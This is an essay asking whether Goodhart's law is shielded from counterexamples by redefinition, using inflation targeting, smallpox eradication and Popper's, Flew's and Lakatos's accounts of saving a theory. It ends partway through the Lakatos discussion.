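# Is Goodhart's law protected from counterexamples by redefinition?

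## What Goodhart's law says, in its several versions

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years as an adviser at the Bank of England. In the standard example, school exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until teachers' pay depends on them and teachers start drilling exam technique. Writers on education, health care and public administration cite the law as a warning against numerical targets. Researchers in artificial intelligence also cite it, because they train systems to raise numerical scores.

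Some targets work, though, and inflation targeting looks like a counterexample to the claim that every measure goes bad when it becomes a target. Goodhart (2016) recounts in *Monetary Regimes* that between 1984 and 1990 New Zealand's government looked for ways to judge its public corporations, and chose the inflation rate for the central bank. According to Dan Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Goodhart himself was one of the international advisers on the Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which put the idea into law. Most central banks now do something similar, and before 2008 consumer price inflation, in Goodhart's words, "remained steadily low".

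Davies thinks inflation targeting is not a counterexample. "An output is an output," he writes, meaning that a central bank that targets inflation is aiming at the thing it cares about, while the law covers only indirect measures that stand in for something else. In an earlier essay, *goodhart as epistemologist*, he treats thermostats and counts of smallpox cases in the same way. He may well be right. But he also calls consumer price inflation a "quite controversial and inaccurate" measure, and one of his readers objected that the index is an indirect measure like any other. If inflation targeting had failed, people might have called the index a proxy and the failure another instance of the law. In that case, no working target could ever count against the law, because success would be enough to put a target outside its scope. Whether the law is protected in this way depends on what people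 assert when they cite it, and they have worded it in ways that make quite different claims.

### Where the wording came from

*Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry written in the first person, traces the law to the early 1970s, when central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists can count money in several ways (cash alone, or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit) and call each count a monetary aggregate. Each central bank chose the aggregate that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart summed up the pattern by saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts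 pressure on it "for control purposes". According to the entry, he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

A reference book that McIntyre (2000) quotes explains the monetary case by the ease with which financial institutions "devise new types of financial assets". If the authorities restrict one kind of money, banks will offer another. Goodhart's entry adds that the authorities also have an incentive to show that they met their targets, and may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to do so.

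Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the 1975 sentence with wedding rings. Ring sales in April probably predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would collapse. Steele also quotes a milder statement by Goodhart, that past relationships carry "no guarantee of their exact continuation" after a change of policy, and suggests that Goodhart may have overstated the point in his famous sentence to give it more impact. Goodhart therefore stated both a weak version of the law, that a relationship might not last, and a stronger one, that it will tend not to.

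The qualification disappeared in the 1990s. Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), a book chapter on how institutions came to hold people to account through numbers, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on the growing audit of British universities, took the idea from Hoskin and gave it the wording most people now know. Professor Alison Wolf, in a lecture on educational assessment, put it as "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable."

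Goodhart wrote about a regularity, meaning a link between two things such as money and prices, and a link can clearly break. Hoskin and Strathern wrote about a measure without saying what it was a good measure of. Their versions also omit "tend to", which turns a forecast about most cases into a statement about all of them.

Another version circulates among people who work on AI safety. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* page defines the law as the claim that a proxy "will cease to be a good proxy" when it becomes the target of optimization pressure. Under this definition, Davies's reply about inflation needs no argument, because the law does not apply to the price index if the index is not a proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, through optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy,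 and they sort these effects by cause. They concede that the term may have become ambiguous through wide use, and that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed.

### Goal, proxy, target and pressure

The exam case is enough to explain the vocabulary. The *goal* is what the person or institution setting a target wants, here that pupils learn mathematics. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the school relies on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that it expects to track the goal. Oliver Braganza, in an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), uses the same example and defines a proxy by this gap: people turn to an indicator because they cannot perfectly assess the underlying goal. The exam score becomes a *target* when somebody starts rewarding or selecting people for raising it. (Some targets, like inflation, are for lowering or holding steady.)

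Write G for the goal and M for the proxy. What is left over is the *discrepancy*, written ξ, so that

M = G + ξ.

Suppose a pupil scores 70, with 60 marks from knowing mathematics and 10 from practice at guessing what examiners ask. Then M is 70, G is 60 and ξ is 10. A proxy is imperfect in the relevant sense when ξ varies, because an exam that gave every pupil the same ten undeserved marks would still rank them exactly by what they knew.

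*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a system selects or trains for a high value of the proxy. For teachers, it might be the size of the bonus. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, a regulator admits only cases where the proxy M is at least some threshold c, and raising c increases the pressure. A university that admits the top 1% of exam scorers applies more pressure than one that admits the top half. The measure of pressure must not depend on whether the goal improved. If a ministry described the pressure as high only in schools where learning had fallen, "high pressure lowers learning" would be true by definition, and no school could be a counterexample.

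As that last case shows, a claim is testable if somebody can name, before looking, an observation that would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific claim. "The bonus will lower what pupils learn" is testable if there is an *independent measure* of learning, one that nobody gains by raising, such as a second exam with no reward attached. Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the claim untestable until the speaker lists the things that could prevent it.

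Goodhart's original remark was testable in this way, and economists tested something close to it. A discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes work by Andersen in 1985 that compared several monetary aggregates across a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted aggregate had a different relationship to the wider economy from the untargeted ones. If they had all behaved alike, that would have been evidence against the remark. The result supports Goodhart, though not conclusively, because a relationship can differ without having collapsed. Central banks had also chosen their aggregates for being unusually steady, and choosing the steadiest of several series partly selects for steadiness that is due to chance. Some of the later breakdown could therefore have happened even if nobody had reacted to the target.

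### Four claims under one name

Someone who cites Goodhart's law may mean that every target fails, that targets tend to fail, that some targets fail badly, or that any imperfect proxy fails if someone optimizes for it hard enough. Different observations would refute each of these claims.

Read literally, Hoskin's and Strathern's sentences mean that every target fails, so a single target that works refutes them. If one school district pays for exam results and its pupils improve just as much on an independent test, the claim is false, whatever happened in other districts. This version is therefore the easiest of the four to test, and probably the hardest to believe once it is spelled out.

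Goodhart's own sentence is closer to "targets tend to fail". The district with the good results does not refute this, just as a healthy smoker does not refute the claim that smoking tends to damage the lungs. To test it, someone would have to list targets without knowing how they had turned out, then check each against an independent measure. Finding that most had worked, or that targeted measures went bad no more often than untargeted ones, would refute the claim. The targets have to be chosen this way because failures make better stories than successes, so a collection of anecdotes will contain too many failures. Whoever makes the claim also has to say what failure rate counts as tending to fail, or no count can settle the matter.

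"Some targets fail badly" is the weakest of the four versions. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, a story that Manheim and Garrabrant retell but warn may not be historical. People bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. One well-documented failure of this kind proves the claim, and only a survey of all targets that found no bad failures could refute it. Commoncog gives a version that is about as weak, taken from Donald Wheeler, a writer on statistical quality control. Wheeler writes that people under pressure to hit a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. This doesn't predict which of the three people will do in a given case, so an institution deciding whether to adopt a particular target learns only that it should be careful.

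The version of Goodhart's law that matters most in arguments about AI is that any imperfect proxy fails if pushed far enough. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the simplest Goodhart effect "cannot be avoided", because an inexact metric necessarily diverges from the goal at the extremes. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that developers often have to use a proxy that is easier to measure than the real objective, and advises them not to optimize it too much. The school district's success doesn't refute the general claim, since a larger bonus might still have ruined the results. To refute it, someone would have to push an imperfect proxy as far as it can go and find the goal still improving at the end. People seldom push a proxy that far, so unless "far enough" is given a figure, a defender can answer any success by saying that more pressure would have led to failure. A claim with a figure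 can be tested, for example that learning will fall once the bonus passes a fifth of a teacher's salary. The parties also need to agree beforehand that the proxy is imperfect, or a defender can wait for the outcome before deciding whether it was.

One working target therefore refutes "every target fails" but not the other three claims. Anyone who quotes Strathern's sentence but responds to a successful target by defending Goodhart's "tend to" or an unspecified "far enough" has switched claims.

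### Two meanings of "a good measure"

All four claims depend on what "fails" means, and the law's best-known wording doesn't define failure either. "Ceases to be a good measure" could mean that the measure no longer gives much information about the goal (*loss of information*) or that the goal itself has got worse (*harm to the goal*).

Strathern's own example was a measure that became less informative. She wrote that the more British universities came to expect an upper second-class degree of their students, the less that degree distinguished one student from another. This does not imply that students knew less, and they may have known more. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist whose similar law dates from about the same period as Goodhart's, distinguished damage to a measure from damage to what it measures. In a sentence that Manheim and Garrabrant quote, he wrote that the more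 an indicator is used in decisions, the more exposed it is to corruption, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

A measure can stop being informative without any harm to the goal it was meant to track. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who changes the grades, which makes the grades useless but leaves the pupils knowing as much as before. The reverse happens if every school in a country moves the same number of hours from history to the tested subjects. Schools that teach well still score higher, so the scores are still useful for comparing schools, but children everywhere know less history.

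A measure can lose much of its information even when nobody cheats and selecting on it still works. Suppose that university applicants' exam scores equal their learning plus an independent discrepancy, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and learning is then about 0.71. If the university admits only the top 1% of scorers, the correlation among those admitted drops to about 0.30, so the score is a much weaker guide to which of them knows more. The average gap between score and learning also widens, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as able. Yet the average admitted student is nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the average applicant in learning, and a stricter cut-off would raise that figure further.

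The same distinction applies to inflation targeting before 2008. The index still measured consumer prices, but policymakers had also come to treat it as a sign of the economy's wider health. According to Gresham College's *Where the Great Experiment went Wrong*, low and stable inflation seemed to show that monetary policy had found the way to end boom and bust. But house prices were rising fast, and stable consumer prices did not guarantee a stable financial system, so low inflation was a weaker guide to the health of the economy than policymakers thought. Whether the target also did harm is a separate and harder question. Goodhart says that some central banks, notably in Britain, let their work on financial stability run down because they believed stable prices would take care of it, which is one way the target could have done harm. To establish the harm, someone would have to compare those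 economies with similar ones that had no inflation target, and the price index alone does not provide that comparison.

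## The replies given when a target works

Whether inflation targeting succeeded depends partly on how much it is to blame for the neglect of financial stability. The eradication of smallpox is a less disputed success, so it is a better test of how people defend the law. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies writes that for anyone who wants to eliminate smallpox, the number of infections is "a very good measure of whether you're winning or not". He means this as a case outside the law's scope. Taken literally, though, Strathern's sentence makes it a counterexample, because the World Health Organization (WHO) made zero cases its target and smallpox disappeared.

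Defenders of the law can answer a success like this in at least five ways. They can say that the count was not a proxy, that some other force held back the pressure towards failure, that the critic has named the wrong goal, that nobody pushed the target hard enough, or that the law describes proxies in general, so no single case refutes it. Each answer changes a different part of the claim. But smallpox is a useful test only if the count worked, and there is some reason to doubt that it did.

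### Did officials hide smallpox cases?

When the WHO began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting some 10 to 15 million people a year, and nobody could observe all those infections. A reader of Davies's later essay, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, pointed out that health officials can only count detected or reported cases, and that they can lower either figure by testing less or by threatening the people who report. The goal was the absence of smallpox, the proxy was the number of reported cases, and the discrepancy was the unreported cases. If officials hid cases to reach zero, the campaign would be an instance of Goodhart's law.

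The reports were wrong by a wide margin. In India, health units sent their figures up through a hierarchy of offices, which usually delayed the reports and sometimes changed them, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with D. A. Henderson, who directed the WHO campaign. In autumn 1973 the campaign began sending workers from village to village with a picture card of the disease to ask about suspected cases in the previous two months. *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter in a history of the eradication, gives the results for the two worst states. In the week before the October search, Uttar Pradesh had reported 354 cases and Bihar 134. The searchers found 5,989 in Uttar Pradesh and 3,826 in Bihar.

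That comparison exaggerates the shortfall because it sets two months of cases against one week of reports. Uttar Pradesh had reported 1,398 cases for August and September together, and Bihar 1,144. The searchers still found three to four times as many, even though they missed whole areas.

Much of this under-reporting probably had nothing to do with a target. The University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* attributes many unreported Indian cases to the stigma and isolation that came with the disease. *India and the Himalayan Area* adds that neither state's health services were working well. People also concealed smallpox long before anyone tried to eradicate it. Our World in Data's *why are there differences between reported and estimated cases of smallpox* quotes a historian who thinks tradesmen in British market towns may have kept quiet about smallpox in their families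 because news of it could ruin a market for more than a year.

There is less evidence that officials distorted records to satisfy the campaign. When the WHO began checking, it found that many countries had failed to report cases, but *Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries* attributes this to a system in which nobody had investigated the reports before 1967. The case closest to Goodhart's law comes from Bhutan. An international committee had to certify the country free of smallpox, and *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence* describes the data it received as deliberately vague, to persuade it that there was nothing to worry about. Here the pressure to meet a target affected a measure, but this doesn't show that anyone hid an ongoing outbreak.

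The count remained reliable because supervisors rechecked villages at random instead of relying on what officials chose to report. After each search, a state team was expected to visit 100 villages, 10 markets and 30 schools, preferably those hardest to reach. The checkers worked for the same programme, so the measure was not fully independent, but the checks made concealment difficult. Better counting also made the campaign look worse. It was the main reason India recorded 88,114 cases in 1973, its highest total since 1958. The last Indian case came little more than 18 months after the first search, and *Smallpox Eradication* dates the last naturally transmitted case anywhere to 26 October 1977, in Somalia. A hidden reservoir would have caused outbreaks since then. The target therefore worked, and the measure became more accurate while people were aiming at it.

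### "It was not a proxy"

Davies would exempt smallpox from the law because a count of infections measures what the campaigners cared about. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* he extends the exemption to inputs such as staff time, since a manager cares directly about costs as well as results. He concedes that some of these things are hard to measure, but he regards inaccuracy as a separate problem from Goodhart's law.

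This not-a-proxy reply narrows the law to indirect measures, and what remains still has content. The smallpox campaign happened to use an indirect measure too. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reviewed 118 publications on the campaign for lessons about malaria, and found that national programmes tended to judge their progress by the number of vaccinations they had performed. Smallpox persisted in unvaccinated groups even where overall vaccination rates were high. The WHO first advised countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, then raised the figure to 100%, and eventually told them to look for cases and vaccinate around those instead. In one campaign, then, the indirect measure misled people and the direct one did not, which is what Davies would expect. (One pair of measures is slight support, and vaccination totals could have misled people without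 anybody trying to inflate them.)

Davies's reply excludes many of the stories that people tell to illustrate Goodhart's law, though its users may not notice this. Those stories are about falsified figures. If inaccuracy in a direct measure is not Goodhart's law, then a health minister who announces false case numbers to meet a target is not an example of it.

It is also hard to say where direct measurement stops. A thermostat, another of Davies's examples, responds to the temperature at its sensor, so one mounted beside a radiator will switch the heating off while the far end of the room is cold. A consumer price index is close to an output if the goal is stable prices, but a proxy if the goal is a healthy economy. One of Davies's readers suspected that the pressure of control was breaking down the link between two per cent inflation and a good economy. Davies can state his exemption in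 advance only if he also states the goal in advance. Stating both produces a narrower law than Strathern's, and evidence from money-supply targets or vaccination totals could refute it.

Some people instead limit the law to proxies that don't cause their goals. This would exclude weight lifted as a proxy for muscle growth, because lifting heavier weights makes muscles grow. In an online exchange about how to test the law, one participant complained that such pairs never count as counterexamples. He said people credit Goodhart when raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, but call the causal link obvious and the test pedantic when raising it helps. He added that successes never surprise people because they are good at seeing causal links after the event, including links that don't exist. Another participant answered that the link might break if you kept going, as when a student studies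 so hard that he burns out and his grades fall.

Smallpox is a counterexample to the law even if we exclude pairs in which improving the measure causes the goal to improve. Infections cause reports, so a fall in reported cases does not cause a fall in infections. If anything, an extra report reduced later infections by bringing a vaccination team to the village.

### "Something held the pressure back"

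According to the offsetting-forces reply, the count was a proxy and the target worked, but there was still a push towards failure. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give a careful version of this idea in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, where they look for a single explanation for Goodhart's law and its many relatives. They call the phenomenon "proxy failure" and define it as any divergence between proxy and goal, including a partial one.

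They make three claims. A system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it. Rewarding or selecting on the proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal. The proxy does diverge when this pressure "is not counterbalanced or constrained by the system". In their view, the pressure arises if the reward has consequences for whoever produces the proxy and if there are many ways to raise the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. For example, a city that pays for dead rats gives people a reason to breed rats as well as kill them, and breeding may be cheaper.

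The pressure "does not guarantee failure", and the paper lists several things that can limit it. Some animal signals are impossible to fake because the quality they advertise also produces them. Grades can inflate and still rank students if universities raise their entry requirements to match. A regulator may tolerate some noise. According to the paper, divergence is also likely to be smaller where the regulator itself faces competition or selection, and larger in institutions with few constraints.

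Suppose a target pushes the discrepancy ξ up by an amount a, and safeguards pull it down by b. An observer sees only the difference, a − b. If exam scores rise two marks more than learning does, a might be 2 and b zero, or a might be 10 and b 8. If scores and learning rise together, a equals b, and both could be large or zero. Anyone who infers b from the outcome can therefore fit every possible result to a positive a. John and colleagues come close to doing this when they suggest that continuing proxy failure "may indicate slack in countervailing pressures". If failure is taken as evidence of weak safeguards and success as evidence of strong ones, no outcome counts against the proposition.

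The way to avoid this problem is to measure the safeguards separately. Physicists do this routinely. Nobody doubts that gravity pulls on a book lying on a table, because gravity and the table can each be studied alone. A comparable test of Goodhart's law would take two similar agencies with the same bonus scheme, remove the inspectors from one, and check whether its figures drift away from an independent measure. John and colleagues give enough detail about stakes and constraints to design such a comparison. They also say that their claim that more complicated systems are more prone to divergence has not yet been rigorously tested.

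For smallpox, the safeguards are on record, including random rechecks and visits to remote villages. Somebody could have predicted in 1973 that the reports would be too low without them, and the October search would have confirmed this. But stigma and slow paperwork would have made the reports too low even without a target, so the search doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to pressure. This reply reduces the law to a warning that targets need inspectors, which is useful to a planner but much weaker than a forecast that the target will fail.

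### "You have the wrong goal"

John and colleagues count the peacock's tail as a proxy failure. In their account, a peahen behaves as if she wanted fit offspring and uses the male's display as a sign of his quality. In runaway selection, tails grow because females prefer them, regardless of what they indicate about health, and a large tail makes a peacock easier for predators to catch.

In a commentary published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that anything has failed. He argues that a peahen's true goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens. A drab healthy male is a bad choice for her because healthy sons with dull tails would mate with few females or none, so the bright tail predicts grandchildren well. He makes the same argument about newborn marsupials, another of the article's examples. Those with strong forearms win the race to their mother's teat, at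 some cost to the rest of their development. If the newborn's goal is to survive and become a mother itself, Nonacs says, selection will produce the best trade-off and "the proxy failure goes away".

The unusually frank reply to him calls his perspective "completely valid" and agrees that, for any system, somebody can always find a goal by which the proxy has not failed. It holds that failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents somebody has picked out, and that no single choice is correct. It still treats the question of whether a long tail reflects some underlying value as worth asking. In its example, a predator on a second island catches the peacocks with longer tails. The birds there would waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness, so the runaway process does harm that the grandchildren of one peahen do not reveal.

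Another commentator, the philosopher Tuomas Pernu, makes the same point about addiction. Drug use is a failure for the person's long-term plans, but from the perspective of the brain's dopamine system "there's a success". Economists have used this move to deny that there is any failure. John and colleagues cite Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking by definition reflects the addict's preferences. This rules out a conflict between behaviour and goal, whatever the evidence.

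Nonacs changed the goal to remove a failure, and a defender of Goodhart's law can do the same to remove a success such as smallpox eradication. Cohen notes that some people at the time saw single-disease campaigns as drawing effort away from basic health services. A defender might say that the real goal was good health care for poor countries, and that the case count was a proxy that failed. This could be right as a criticism of the campaign, but the same reply could dismiss almost any success, because some desirable thing gets worse during almost any successful programme. The WHO declared the goal of eradication before the results came in. To rule out redefinition after the fact, a critic who wants to judge the campaign by another standard needs to have named that standard, and a way to measure it, at the same stage.

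Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals’ perverse effects on proxies*, goes further than either side. He thinks proxies should not be classed as failures or successes, because in most cases an abstract goal with many meanings cannot be translated into a single concrete measure. In his view, what people call success is a society's willingness to keep up an illusion. This may describe "educational quality" fairly well, but it fits smallpox badly, since the absence of a virus is not an abstract goal and does not depend on anyone pretending. Applied consistently, his view would remove every failure from the law's record along with every success.

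### "Nobody has pushed it hard enough"

A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, gives the not-enough-pressure reply. The commenter considers pairs of quantities to decide where the law should hold, including an object's mass and the number of protons and neutrons in it. Someone who wanted a heavier object could safely aim for more of these particles. But the commenter adds that "a powerful enough optimizer could eventually make a black hole", and then the correlation would break and Goodhart's law would apply.

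This reply is at least specific, since it names the mechanism and roughly where the link would fail. The commenter also accepts that some correlations in physics are unbreakable, and so does not claim that every proxy eventually fails. The same reply is less informative without a mechanism. For a weightlifter who is still getting stronger, there must be some weight at which the training stops helping, but knowing this doesn't help him predict whether it will work next month.

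Another commenter under the post claims that nobody has produced a counterexample outside the law's "built in exceptions", and names two. In the first, the proxy is close enough to the goal that maximizing it is harmless. In the second, people gain too little from the proxy to bother maximizing it. His example of the second is age, which shops use for senior discounts and schools use for placing children. Together, the exceptions can explain any target that works, because a defender can conclude that the proxy was close to the goal if the incentive was strong, or that the incentive was weak if the proxy was crude. The exceptions become informative if somebody rates how close the proxy is to the goal and how strong the incentive is before learning the outcome.

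The age example also shows how easily one reply can be substituted for another. Few people lie about their age to get a cheap cinema ticket, and this could be because the saving is small or because a forged birth certificate is hard to obtain. If the reason is the small saving, a discount of several thousand pounds should lead many people to pose as pensioners. If the reason is the difficulty of forgery, which is an offsetting force, then making documents easier to forge should have the same effect even at the present discount.

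The smallpox campaign reduced reported cases to zero, so a defender of Goodhart's law who measures pressure by the level of the proxy cannot reply that the campaign applied too little. The defender could instead measure pressure by the stakes, and argue that the case count would have failed as a measure if governments had jailed every doctor who reported a case. That is very likely true, but the campaign had no such policy, and the argument doesn't apply to the targets people actually set until someone specifies how severe the punishment must be.

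### "The law is not about single cases"

*The reverse Goodhart problem* asks why anyone expects proxies to fail. It separates two claims. The first is that maximizing a proxy will usually improve the goal less than maximizing the goal directly, which the paper calls a tautology. The second is that the goal will at some point start to fall as the proxy rises. This claim is substantive, and the paper shows that it cannot hold for every pair of proxy and goal.

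His construction takes a proxy M and a goal G that it eventually harms, and defines a new goal, G′ = 2M − G. Within the ordinary range M and G are about equal, so G′ is about equal to M too, and M looks like a good proxy for both. Suppose teachers raise exam scores (M) by 10 and learning (G) by only 6. G′ then rises by 14. If the gain in scores grows to 20 while the gain in learning falls to 2, G′ is up by 38. The target that eventually harms G therefore keeps improving G′. He concludes that people who expect targets to backfire must be relying on special knowledge about human goals, since the mathematics alone permits either outcome.

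Several commenters called this cheating. One compared it to drawing the bull's-eye after firing the shot, because the definition of G′ contains the proxy. The most relevant reply came from a commenter who said that Goodhart's law, as he understood it, "isn't a claim about any single proxy-goal pair" but about the set of all potential proxies. If you choose a proxy only because it has correlated with your goal so far, the chance that it will still do so near the optimum is virtually zero.

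This *general-tendency reply* rightly protects the law from one success, just as one good school district did not refute "targets tend to fail", but it does not protect the law from many. Suppose "virtually zero" means one proxy in a thousand. A random sample of 20 proxies would then contain two or more good ones only about once in 5,000 attempts, so two working targets in such a sample would be strong evidence that the figure is wrong. The reply becomes untestable only if the defender gives no figure or treats every success as unrepresentative.

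The commenter does leave room for that second move. His claim covers only proxies chosen for past correlation, and he accepts that any further knowledge changes the odds. Real institutions usually know more than a correlation. Health officials trusted case counts because they knew that the virus caused a recognizable rash. The commenter who discussed black holes proposes a similar repair, in which the law applies by default unless there is a "good reason" to expect the link to hold outside the conditions already observed. Smallpox then falls outside the law again, but on grounds that anyone could have written down in 1967. The monetary aggregates of the 1970s would still fall under it if central banks had only a good tracking record to rely on. This leaves a sensible rule about evidence, that past correlation alone is a poor reason to trust a target.

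| Reply | What it redefines | Could a defender have stated it before the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Not a proxy | The scope: only indirect measures count | Yes, by naming the goal and listing which measures are direct |
| Offsetting forces | The prediction: a pressure towards failure replaces failure | Yes, by naming the safeguards and measuring them separately |
| Wrong goal | The goal | Only by recording the other goal, and a measure of it, at the start |
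| Not enough pressure | The conditions: a target counts only above some strength | Only with a figure for the strength or a mechanism that locates the break |
| General tendency | The subject: proxies as a class replace any one proxy | Yes, with a failure rate and a rule for choosing the sample |

A reply may still be an excuse if somebody could have given it in advance but nobody did. Davies's distinction between outputs and intermediate measures is old and applies to many cases. But a defender who classifies case counts as outputs only after hearing that smallpox was eradicated has based his rule on the result.

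### Failures that nobody questions

When a measure fails, people rarely ask whether it was really a proxy. A commenter under *The reverse Goodhart problem* thinks the law began when Goodhart saw many measures diverge from their goals for the worse and none for the better, and named the pattern. If only successful measures are questioned as proxies, the list of failures will grow while the list of successes stays short, whatever the true proportions.

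John and colleagues present a table of about two dozen examples, from the Vietnam War's body counts to the sweet taste that the brain rewards as a sign of nutrition, with a column for who claimed that the proxy had failed. They included cases where earlier writers had invoked the law "explicitly or implicitly", and added several of their own. They took the 20 commentaries they received, many with new examples, as confirmation of their main proposition. The examples suggest that the pattern occurs in many fields, but they can't show how often targets fail, because nobody was collecting the ones that worked. John and colleagues admit to having worried that "trying to explain everything would end up explaining nothing".

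The defenders' questions also separate real failures from unproven ones. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a cent for each rat's tail to reduce the number of rats. The goal was explicit from the beginning, tails are not the same thing as a smaller rat population, and the payment was enough to bring in thousands of tails. But people cut the tails off living rats, and some bred rats for the money. This is a real failure by any of the standards above. The same table lists elections, with votes as the proxy and good governance as the goal. The paper says that vote buying and insincere promises "clearly fit the pattern", but also that the goal is difficult to define in social systems of this kind. Until somebody defines it and finds a measure of governance other than votes, defenders have no more right to count elections as a failure than Davies's critics have to count inflation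 as a success.

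## When changing a claim to save it is legitimate

Scientists often save a theory by adding something to it, and they are often right to do so. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. Astronomers tried the same repair when Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed, which they called Vulcan. Both repairs were legitimate, even though the second failed, because each predicted where astronomers would find a planet. The replies that defend Goodhart's law against examples of targets that work may be repairs of this kind or may only be excuses, and philosophers have proposed several ways of telling the difference.

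### Popper's rules for repairs

Popper discussed such repairs in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He imagines a conventionalist opponent, who thinks that people make the laws of nature as they make definitions, so no observation can refute a law. Popper lists four ways this opponent can respond when an experiment contradicts a theory: add an auxiliary hypothesis (an extra assumption that explains the result), change a definition, doubt the experimenter, or doubt the theorist, on the ground that a cleverer one would derive the awkward result from the theory.

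The replies to the smallpox case fit this list fairly well. The offsetting-forces reply adds an assumption, and the not-a-proxy and wrong-goal replies change definitions. Suspecting officials of hiding cases means doubting the experimenter, which is proper when searchers can check. The not-enough-pressure reply, if it gives no figure, resembles the fourth item because it relies on a result that nobody has yet obtained.

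Popper concedes that the conventionalist's position is consistent. He also thinks that nobody can tell from a theory's logical form whether it is an empirical claim or a disguised definition, because this depends on how its supporters treat it. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether Goodhart's law is falsifiable in itself. One person can quote Strathern's sentence as a forecast and another as a definition, and the difference will only show when a measure becomes a target and remains a good measure.

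Popper therefore proposes a rule for each way of escaping refutation. An auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before. His example of a good one is Wolfgang Pauli's principle that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, which forbids many arrangements of electrons. His bad example is George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that moving bodies shrink slightly in the direction of travel. This explained why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Popper at first thought that it predicted nothing else. He admitted in a later footnote that this was a mistake, though he still regarded the hypothesis as less testable than Einstein's relativity. A repair can therefore be partly *ad hoc*, and some defences of Goodhart's law may be too.

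Under this rule, replying that "something must have held the pressure back" is unacceptable because it rules nothing out. Replying that "random rechecks held the pressure back" is acceptable, and strengthens the law, because it implies that a similar campaign with the same stakes but no rechecks should not produce equally accurate figures.

Popper also allows people to change definitions if they treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh, but he forbids them to change how they use a word without saying so. Someone who limits Goodhart's law to indirect measures therefore can't simply carry over the evidence for the wide law, and has to check again which of the famous failures of measures fit the narrow one.

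One of his points favours the law's defenders. In his view, a few stray observations don't refute a theory, because refutation needs an effect that others can reproduce. A single target that worked for reasons nobody understands is therefore little threat to the law, but a method of setting targets that worked wherever people tried it would be a serious one.

### Scotsmen, whales and polyhedra

The British philosopher Antony Flew gave the best-known example of changing a word's meaning without saying so. A Scotsman reads in his Sunday paper about a sex crime in England and says that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads that a man in Aberdeen has done something worse, and he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. He first used "Scotsman" to mean a man from Scotland, but now he uses it to mean a man from Scotland who behaves well, so no crime report can count against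 his claim. Flew thought the Scotsman should have retreated to a claim about most Scots.

The same form of words can be correct, however. If somebody says that all fish breathe through gills and a friend mentions whales, it is reasonable to answer that a whale isn't a true fish. Anderson (2017), in *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?*, suggests that context can explain why the move is not always a fallacy, and gives conversations about classification as an example. Excluding whales is easy to defend because biologists can classify them as mammals without looking at their lungs, since whales are warm-blooded and suckle their young. There is no comparable fact about the man in Aberdeen. Davies's exclusion of smallpox counts is like the exclusion of whales if he has a reason for it other than the campaign's success.

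Mathematicians have gone through a longer series of such exclusions over a formula of Leonhard Euler's. For many solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with bevelled edges gives 0. Imre Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher influenced by Popper but also critical of him. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) depicts an imaginary class arguing over what to do about such counterexamples.

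Some of the class use *monster-barring*, redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes monsters as objects that people did not have in mind when they proposed the conjecture. Others use *exception-barring*, accepting the counterexample and limiting the claim, either by excluding exceptions one at a time or by restricting it to solids that seem safe. A third group adjusts the monster by reinterpreting it. One star-shaped solid gives −6 if its faces are twelve interlocking stars, but counting the same surface as sixty triangles gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. The wrong-goal reply is similar, since Nonacs kept the same peacock and tail but reinterpreted what the peahen wanted.

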